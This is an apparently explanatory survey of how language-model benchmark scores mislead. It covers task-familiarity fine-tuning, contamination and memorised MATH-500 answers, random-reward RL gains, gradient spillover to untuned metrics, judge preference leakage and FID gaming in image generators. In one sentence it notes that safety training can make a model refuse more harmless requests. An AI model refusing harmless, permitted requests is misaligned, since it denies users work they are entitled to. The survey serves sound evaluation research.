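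Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models in stages and measured how much training compute a model needed before its accuracy began to improve. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, improvement began at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after it. The small models evidently had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests, but it didn't show in their scores until they had learned to answer by picking a letter.

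Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If so, a smoother measure such as the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the model's assigned probabilities, should show gradual improvement. On MMLU, the jump remained even with the Brier score. The cloze format did give a smoother curve, even with ordinary accuracy as the measure. Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests are therefore weak evidence that an ability is new, though little follows about jumps on other kinds of tests.

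### What the inference depends on

The authors assume that a model's date affects its compute and its amount of practice, that compute may also affect practice, and that all three affect the score. Giving every model the same fine-tuning is meant to bring them all to the same level of practice. But the models start with different amounts, so this works only if practice *saturates*, meaning that beyond some point more of it has no effect. That is plausible here, since the newer models gained little and the older ones caught up.

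They must also assume that fine-tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The classifier could not distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones, which supports this assumption. But the classifier compared only compute and benchmark scores, and two models with the same score could still differ in other ways.

A finding of no significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. In the paper's causal analysis, the part of the newer models' advantage that practice doesn't explain is −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9. That gives a rough 95% interval of −2.2 to 1.4, so any remaining lead is small. On GSM8K the estimate is zero, but the standard error is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage or disadvantage of about six points.

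The GSM8K result could also mean that the newer models were better at mathematics at release because they had trained on more of it. Fine-tuning all the models on the same 600,000 problems may then have taught the older ones the mathematics they lacked, as well as the format of the test. The cloze results suggest that the gap on MMLU was mostly about format, but the study has no comparable experiment for GSM8K.

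The adjustment worked less evenly on five harder benchmarks. Newer models led on all five at equal compute. After the models were trained on the same practice data as before, the lead almost vanished on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test, and was no longer significant on BBH, a varied set of hard tasks. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, to 2.4 points, and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, and both remaining leads were significant. The authors suspect that the practice data didn't match these tests well enough, since MMLU Pro offers ten options and the practice questions mostly had four. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the adjusted lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That fits their explanation, but real improvement in the newer models could account for part of what remains.

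### Cost, secret data and models as shipped

Giving every model the same fine-tuning takes an evaluator a lot of compute. The authors used about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune the models and about 400 to run the benchmarks. Pretraining takes far more, but the evaluator must repeat the fine-tuning for each new kind of task.

The evaluator also needs suitable data. If nobody has any, no developer can have gained an advantage from it. The adjustment is harder when a developer has trained on proprietary task data, such as a large collection of expert-written exam questions. An evaluator with only public data may be unable to bring the other models up to the same level, and the remaining gap will look like superior ability. Some commercial providers also restrict fine-tuning by outsiders, which makes the adjustment hard or impossible.

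Even when it works, common fine-tuning measures how well a model can perform after further training. That is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents, but a school that wants to use a chatbot tomorrow needs to know how well it performs as released. The authors argue that people rarely use base models without adapting them. This argument is weaker for chat models, which people do use as released. Among the study's 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones also lost their lead after common fine-tuning, though that lead had been smaller to begin with.

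### Do rankings agree better after common fine-tuning?

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to many more benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt are from the same group, while Zhang is a new lead author and not the Zhang behind SIREN. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training split for five epochs at three learning rates, kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, and scored it on the test split, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

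They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average *τ* across benchmarks was 0.52 when they tested the models directly and 0.76 after common fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed, on average, on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

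The largest change was for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark whose ranking had agreed little with the others. Its average *τ* rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A buyer would expect the two mathematics benchmarks to agree because they test the same subject, and their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The paper also compares benchmark rankings with rankings by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. To make sure that no model had seen the text, it uses only articles and posts from 2025, after all the models had come out. The average agreement between the perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after it. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings afterwards with a *τ* of 0.78. If fine-tuning had put the models in an arbitrary order, perplexity measured beforehand should not have predicted that order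 so well.

Some of the agreement is probably due to the choice of models and tests. The largest model has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any test will rank models that far apart correctly. But rankings of the same models agreed much less when the models were tested directly, so size alone can't explain the improvement. The authors also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This made the remaining set more favourable to the method. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so it is unclear how far the result extends to long written answers or computer programs.

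Zhang and colleagues recommend making the procedure a default part of benchmarking, alongside direct tests. A ranking that agrees across benchmarks helps a developer choose a model to build on, because a result on one task is likely to carry over to another. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) advises people who want a model that works immediately to use ordinary leaderboards instead. Zhang leaves open whether fine-tuning that takes less compute would give the same rankings.

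### Practice without a training set

The choice of practice data can change the scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. An evaluator who picks the practice data could therefore influence which models score higher, even unintentionally.

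Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the algorithm rewards the answers that match the most common one. The evaluator never gives the model the correct answers to these questions. On GSM8K, with one small model, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote among them means little.

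To check whether training on test questions without their answers causes overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost equally well on both halves.

Wang and Heckel also used the procedure to compare training recipes. Researchers had reported that various recipes improved the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by about 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the models trained from it the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its lead. For most of the other recipes, the reported gain seems to have come largely from making the model familiar with the task.

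### When random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually gives a reward of 1 when the model's final answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved when the rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewards that carried no information about mathematics therefore produced nearly three quarters of the method's apparent benefit.

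Wu, Zhang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and looked for an explanation. They used coin-flip rewards, rewards for a popular wrong answer, and rewards given only for wrong answers. The first two noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B or harmed it.

Part of the gain came from an unfairly low starting score. The researchers had started by using the base model with a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. A base model isn't trained on this formatting, and using it sharply lowered the model's score. Much of the later improvement only restored the performance the model already had without the template.

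Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 models had memorised MATH-500 by showing them only the beginning of each problem. One problem asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, which stop before 2<sup>24</sup>, a Qwen2.5 model completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. When shown the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

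They then built a test that no model could have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them, joined by 1 to 20 operations. The answers often had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have paid out. Instead, the researchers gave partial credit. For the model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, the reward was

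*r* = 1 − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|/(|*b*| + 10<sup>−6</sup>), 1).

On these problems, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising its performance above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

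### How a random reward can have any effect

With coin-flip rewards, the algorithm should raise the probability of each answer as often as it lowers it. The bias comes from *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, here to between 80% and 120% of its old value. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push the probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper one. If the old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. If it was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Training therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already likely.

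Wu and colleagues argue that for MATH-500 this means memorised answers. They have strong evidence that the model has seen the test, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect, because long sums with random numbers differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. A model's predictions are naturally less certain at each step of such a sum, and the researchers themselves say that clipping has little effect on uncertain tokens. Random rewards might therefore fail on these sums even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

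Later work is divided. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which responded to an earlier version of the study, agrees that leakage is a valid concern but proposes that a model may simply be well suited to a task. Its evidence includes two sets of reasoning problems on which Qwen2.5 and another model did well without any sign of having memorised them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation, based on a comparison of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on faulty rewards. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern of contamination, while Llama and OLMo models did not. On LiveMathBench the gains were marginal, and answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

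*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists three possible explanations for the gains. The first is that the model remembers the benchmark problems. The second, from Shao and colleagues, is that clipping strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style like computer code, which helps with mathematics. The third is that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to clipping, since some researchers have found the effect outside the Qwen family and calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the review considers the question open. It also reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition too recent for the model to have seen.

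Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who tests a new training method only on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 can't tell whether it works better than random rewards without also training with random rewards. The same problem affects Wang and Heckel's evidence, because their main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math models and included MATH-500. Rewarding the most common answer may partly have helped those models retrieve memorised answers, and testing on the other half of MATH-500 wouldn't reveal this if both halves had leaked. They did find a similar pattern in a Llama model, where a reported gain of 49.4 points on MATH-500 shrank to 5.8 after both versions had the same practice. The base version scored only 0.6% when tested directly, but 40.5% with practice.

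## Why do metrics move that nobody tuned on?

A language model uses largely the same parameters for every task. When a developer tunes it on multiple-choice science questions, training changes parameters that the model also uses to answer history questions and write programs, so its scores on history and programming tests can change too. For one small training step, the developer can use calculus to predict the direction and approximate size of the change.

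### One training step, two losses

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right answers. Let *w* be the model's parameters, *L<sub>A</sub>* its loss on the fitted metric and *L<sub>B</sub>* its loss on some other metric. The gradient ∇*L<sub>A</sub>* is a vector that points in the direction in which *L<sub>A</sub>* rises fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters the opposite way by a small step size *η*:

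Δ*w* = −*η*∇*L<sub>A</sub>*

The change in the other loss is approximately the inner product of this movement with that loss's own gradient:

Δ*L<sub>B</sub>* ≈ ∇*L<sub>B</sub>* · Δ*w* = −*η* ∇*L<sub>A</sub>* · ∇*L<sub>B</sub>*

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For two gradients, it is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, and then both losses fall. It is negative if they point in broadly opposite directions and zero if they are at right angles.

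Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient of the fitted loss is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. The step moves the parameters by (−0.02, −0.01) and lowers the fitted loss by 0.01 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.05. Three other tests might respond like this:

| Test | Gradient of its loss | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.03 (improves) |
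| Mathematics | (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | +0.01 (worsens) |
| Programming | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 (stays put) |

The same reasoning applies when safety training makes a model refuse more harmless requests, or when tuning an image generator on one quality statistic changes others computed from different image features.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this formula to measure how much each training example had helped or harmed a model's answer to a given test example. They call the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents. To check the approximation, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss, step by step, for 100 test images, finding a correlation of 0.978. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this first-order term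 dominates during short stretches of training if the learning rate is fairly small and the gradients stay bounded.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change from step to step. The total effect is the sum over all the steps, so a test score can still move later even if its gradient starts at right angles to that of the fitted loss. Curvature adds a further small change at each step. If the programming loss in the example curves upwards equally in all directions, with a second derivative of 1, the step raises it by ½ × (0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.00025. That is only 1/200 of the drop in the fitted loss, but such changes can add up over many steps.

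A change in loss doesn't always change the score. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes, or stops being, the model's top choice. A model can assign slightly more probability to the right answer on every question without getting any more questions right.

Two randomly chosen directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so tuning on one benchmark should barely affect the score on another if the two have nothing in common. A noticeable change in the score on an untuned benchmark therefore suggests that the two share something.

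### What two benchmarks can share

A metric that nobody tuned on may move because it shares a question format with a benchmark the model was tuned on. This is probably why the newer models' advantage on MMLU also appeared on ARC and HellaSwag once researchers rewrote those tests as multiple choice. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found a related effect on a score designed to show whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. Fine-tuning a Pythia model on MMLU slightly raised this score for other question-answering datasets, though it stayed far below the range that indicates contamination. The score didn't rise for books from Project Gutenberg. The experiment measured signs of exposure, not accuracy, so it shows that the model had picked up something common to the question sets but not how much that affected its benchmark scores.

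Two benchmarks, or a benchmark and a training set, may also draw on the same source material. UltraFeedback, a popular collection of prompts for fine-tuning, includes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A developer who uses UltraFeedback to make a model more helpful may therefore train it on TruthfulQA without meaning to. Similarly, ArenaHard is an automatic benchmark made from difficult prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports training runs that differed only in their share of Arena data. As that share rose, the win rate on ArenaHard increased from 23.5% to 49.9%, without broader gains.

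Training a model on a translated benchmark can raise its score on the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test sets of MMLU, ARC Challenge and MathQA into seven languages and trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, to memorise one translated set at a time. They then tested the models on the English originals. MMLU scores rose in all 14 cases, by 1.4 to 17.4 points, and MathQA scores rose by 38 to 53 points. ARC Challenge scores varied widely, rising in seven cases and falling in seven. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations were the cause, since they had used Llama 3 8B as the translator. Training on European languages generally raised the English scores more than training on Chinese, Japanese or Korean did.

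These models were deliberately overfitted to whole test sets, so their gains are much larger than a few stray translations would cause. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), which extends this kind of experiment to Arabic, cites earlier findings that models can also recall memorised English material when prompted in other languages. A multilingual benchmark made by translating an English one is therefore not independent of it.

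### When the same model teaches and grades

Benchmark makers often use a strong language model to judge answers to open-ended questions, and developers use the same models to write training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers.

They gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They compared these "students" in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the "teachers" that had written the answers as judges. Their bias score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

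| Pair of teachers | Arena-Hard, two student models | AlpacaEval 2.0, two student models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7%, 37.1% | 18.4%, 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1%, 25.4% | 19.8%, 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5%, 1.0% | 1.4%, 2.3% |

The bias appears on both benchmarks, although the researchers trained on neither. A developer who imitates the judge's style can therefore gain on every test that uses that judge. Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but their main results only partly support this, because every large score comes from a pair that includes Gemini. The score can't detect a preference that both judges share, so the score for GPT-4o and Llama may be small because they rate similar answers highly, in which case each would favour the other's students about as much as its own.

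### Composite indices

A composite index can move without any learning. Suppose a model's true score is 60 on each of five equally weighted tests, and tuning inflates one score by 10 points. The index rises from 60 to (70 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 60)/5 = 62. A better model that scores 61 on every test now ranks lower.

If an index averages five tests and tuning on one of them raises its score by 10 points, the index rises by 2 points. If practice with the format also adds 3 points to each of two other tests, the index rises by (10 + 3 + 3)/5 = 3.2 points. Some indices rescale their tests so that random guessing scores zero. On a test with four options per question, this stretches the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score to 100, so a gain of 10 raw points becomes 13.3 and adds about 2.7 points to the index.

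### Looking for rewritten test questions in Olmo 3's data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026, later revised) provides the most detailed evidence on how gains spread from one set of questions to others. The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining and midtraining data, with the sources in their original proportions, and compared each test question with about 350 million pieces of text.

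The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each test question and each training text, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the two programming benchmarks, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the closest matches and classified which were semantic duplicates. For MuSR, the researchers inspected the closest matches by hand, and for ZebraLogic, they checked the closest matches for exact copies.

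| Benchmark | What it tests | Duplicates in the data searched |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Solving murder mysteries | None |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles, few semantic duplicates |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Semantic duplicates of 77.5% of problems |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | Semantic duplicates of every problem |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the authors think direct training on the puzzles is the likely cause.

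The figures for programming depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The researchers count it as a duplicate of a training problem of finding the largest sum of any run of adjacent numbers in a list. The same method solves both, once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Among the duplicates they classified by type, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP were pairs of different problems with the same algorithm. Only 10% and 19% were ordinary paraphrases in the same language. Many MBPP tasks, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain them.

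In a small check against human labels, the Gemini grader also wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. Searching more matches for each problem makes at least one such error more likely. The 90% of MBPP problems whose single closest match was a duplicate is therefore a safer figure than the 100% found by searching many matches. The equivalent of the 90% figure for CodeForces is 28%. The grader also missed about 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem was a harder version of the test problem, which lowered the counts. The researchers also searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

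### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or rewritten versions of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the answers. They could duplicate MuSR mysteries cleanly because each is generated from a tree of facts, and a new story from the same tree has the same solution. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote new Python solutions that passed the original tests. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes.

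They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark: True Detective for MuSR, ARC Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training data | Half used for training | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66.0 (whole set) | 66.0 (whole set) | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: retold stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic: none | 36.9 (whole set) | 36.9 (whole set) | 50.1 |
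| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP: none | 46.4 (whole set) | 46.4 (whole set) | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: rewritten tasks | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, almost the same as on the ones it had trained on, so it seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle. In a shorter run, students of a stronger teacher scored higher, which supports this reading. Students of Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, reached 86% to 87%, while students of GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, reached 81% to 83%.

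The paper calls this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the improvement extends to new questions of the same kind but no further. Scores on True Detective, which also consists of mysteries, stayed flat. This is weak evidence that the improvement is limited, because Olmo 3 does little better than chance on True Detective, so a real improvement might not show. Better evidence comes from six general benchmarks, none of which moved by more than 1.4 points after training on MuSR.

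The results for ZebraLogic and MBPP are less clear. Olmo 3 had already seen about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were familiar. Rewording hardly helped, and combining rewording with shuffled clues and new categories lowered the score on both halves by more than 8 points. With MBPP, rewritten tasks raised HumanEval by 11.7 points, more than they raised MBPP. The HumanEval gain is a little over twice its standard error. The model may have become better at programming, or it may have learned habits that suit short Python tests, and the HumanEval score alone isn't enough to tell which.

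### A smaller dose in three models

A training set made up entirely of benchmark duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers also tried a mixture. They had estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. To apply this rate to MuSR, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. A second version used 500 exact copies instead, and a third, clean version kept all the ordinary examples. They trained Olmo 3 7B and two Qwen base models on each version for ten epochs.

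| Model | Half | Clean data | Rewritten mysteries | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Used for training | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Used for training | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Used for training | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

When trained on data that included rewritten mysteries, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. Replicating the result on two Qwen models strengthens it considerably, because the evidence from Olmo 3 alone is fragile. Olmo 3 showed no advantage on the unseen half after five epochs, and part of its later lead came from a 6.4-point drop in the clean model's score.

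The reported p-values compare scores across questions and don't cover variation between training runs. The amount of duplication is also realistic only for a single question. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data (500 examples), and the model saw each one ten times. None of these examples duplicates a mystery from the unseen half, so for that half they are only practice with the test task.

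### Why a held-out half is a weak control

Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on one half of MATH-500 and testing on the other. If a model does equally well on both halves, it can't have gained much by memorising particular answers.

The difference between the two halves measures only the part of the gain that is tied to particular questions. After training on exact copies of MuSR questions, both halves rose by more than 21 points but differed by only 0.6, so the check missed nearly all of the gain, which came from practice that helped both halves equally. The check would have worked well for exact copies of MBPP tasks, where the halves differed by about 14 points and the unseen half rose by only 2.4.

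On the gradient account, the losses on the two halves should have very similar gradients because both halves have the same format, kind of story and steps of reasoning. A training step that lowers one loss will usually lower the other. The held-out half's score is therefore an indirectly affected metric, even though its questions are unseen. The same is true of an official test split when the developer has trained on the matching training split.

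The score on a held-out half therefore reliably predicts performance only on more questions of exactly the same kind. The study recommends also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. This helps, but tuning on one benchmark can also affect scores on a related one, as when HumanEval scores rose after training on MBPP.

### How to tell whether a metric is affected

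An evaluator can test whether tuning indirectly affects a metric that nobody tuned on by tuning two copies of the same model with identical settings. She tunes one on the target data, such as the training split of a science benchmark, and the other on the same amount of unrelated data. Then she compares how far each copy's score on that metric has moved from the original model's score.

She needs the second copy because almost any fine-tuning changes scores. In the MuSR mixture experiment, fine-tuning on clean data alone raised Qwen3's score on the unseen half by 7.8 points. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gain would have looked like an effect of the mysteries.

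She should also repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine such things as the order of the training examples. With *k* runs of each kind and standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> between runs, the standard error of the difference in average shifts is

√(*s*<sub>1</sub>²/*k* + *s*<sub>2</sub>²/*k*).

With five runs of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on either side. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that differences under 2 points don't matter for her purpose, and gets these invented results after tuning on science questions:

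| Metric | Average shift, science data (s.d.) | Average shift, unrelated data (s.d.) | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | +4.0 (0.6) | +0.4 (0.5) | +3.6 (2.8 to 4.4) | Indirectly affected |
| Programming | −0.2 (0.9) | +0.1 (0.8) | −0.3 (−1.5 to 0.9) | Untouched |
| Translation | +2.5 (3.0) | +0.5 (2.8) | +2.0 (−2.2 to 6.2) | Undecided |

Neither the programming nor the translation result is statistically significant, but only the programming score can be treated as unchanged, because its whole interval lies within 2 points of zero. The translation score could have moved by 6 points. More runs might show whether it moved.

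Published experiments rarely meet this standard. The MuSR mixture experiment comes close, with equal amounts of data and identical settings, but the researchers don't report how much the results vary between seeds. An academic group can fine-tune a small model with five seeds, but hardly anyone could repeat a full pretraining run five times.

The choice of unrelated data determines what the comparison measures. If the second copy trains on ordinary web text, the comparison measures every effect of the science questions, including practice with multiple choice. If it trains on multiple-choice questions about cooking, both copies get the same practice with the format, and the remaining difference comes mostly from the science. An evaluator who wants to know why a history score moved could run both comparisons.

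The test's conclusion applies only to that model and that amount of training. Olmo 3's score on unseen mysteries would have seemed unaffected after five epochs, but after ten it was 11 points above the clean model's. The test works best on a starting model with little exposure to the target task, because gains from practice can level off.

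## What happens when image generators are trained on the statistic that ranks them?

An image generator turns random noise into pictures, and there is no correct picture to check each one against. Researchers therefore use a single number to measure how a large set of generated images differs from a large set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced as more consistent than the earlier Inception Score. For years, developers mostly tuned on FID indirectly, by keeping whatever changes lowered it. In 2026, researchers found a practical way to train large generators on it directly. They can also score the same images with many close variants of FID, which makes it unusually easy to see what else changes when a developer tunes on one statistic.

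### How FID works

To compute FID, a researcher runs both sets of images, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes. Just before it picks a class, the network represents each image as 2,048 numbers, called features. The researcher calculates the mean of every feature in each set, and a covariance matrix that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the real images have mean *μ<sub>r</sub>* and covariance Σ<sub>*r*</sub>, and the generated images *μ<sub>g</sub>* and Σ<sub>*g*</sub>, then

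FID = ‖*μ<sub>r</sub>* − *μ<sub>g</sub>*‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>*r*</sub> + Σ<sub>*g*</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>*r*</sub>Σ<sub>*g*</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values are better.

With only one feature, each covariance matrix is just a variance, and the trace term becomes *σ<sub>r</sub>*² + *σ<sub>g</sub>*² − 2*σ<sub>r</sub>σ<sub>g</sub>*. The formula then simplifies to

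FID = (*μ<sub>r</sub>* − *μ<sub>g</sub>*)² + (*σ<sub>r</sub>* − *σ<sub>g</sub>*)².

If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

Because the formula uses only means and covariances, very different sets of images can have a distance of zero. Suppose the real values form a bell curve around 5, while half of the generated images have a value of exactly 3 and the other half exactly 7. The generated values also have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the distance is zero. *What FID Hides* (2026) takes this to an extreme with 512 images that look like pure noise, optimised to match the statistics of real photographs. They got an FID of 24.7, which was better than the score of real photographs held out for comparison. (Scores for such small sets aren't comparable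 with scores for 50,000 images.)

### Lower FID without better pictures

The features that FID uses are one simple step away from Inception's class scores. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated the consequences in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception's highest-scoring class for a portrait is often an accessory such as "seat belt" or "bow tie". A portrait generator can therefore lower its FID by producing the right proportion of images that Inception classifies as "seat belt".

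To find out how much this matters, the researchers tested finished generators without changing them. For each of five datasets, they generated 250,000 candidate images and weighted them to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities. On portraits, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The images with the highest and lowest weights included realistic pictures and visibly flawed ones in about equal proportions, although an improvement of that size should be obvious to the eye.

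The researchers also measured the selected images with three other *encoders*, networks that turn images into features. These were ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which learned without class labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

| Images | Change in FID | With ResNet-50 | With SwAV | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
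| Cats | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

An evaluator who checked the FID result with ResNet-50 would have seen what looked like independent confirmation of a large improvement.

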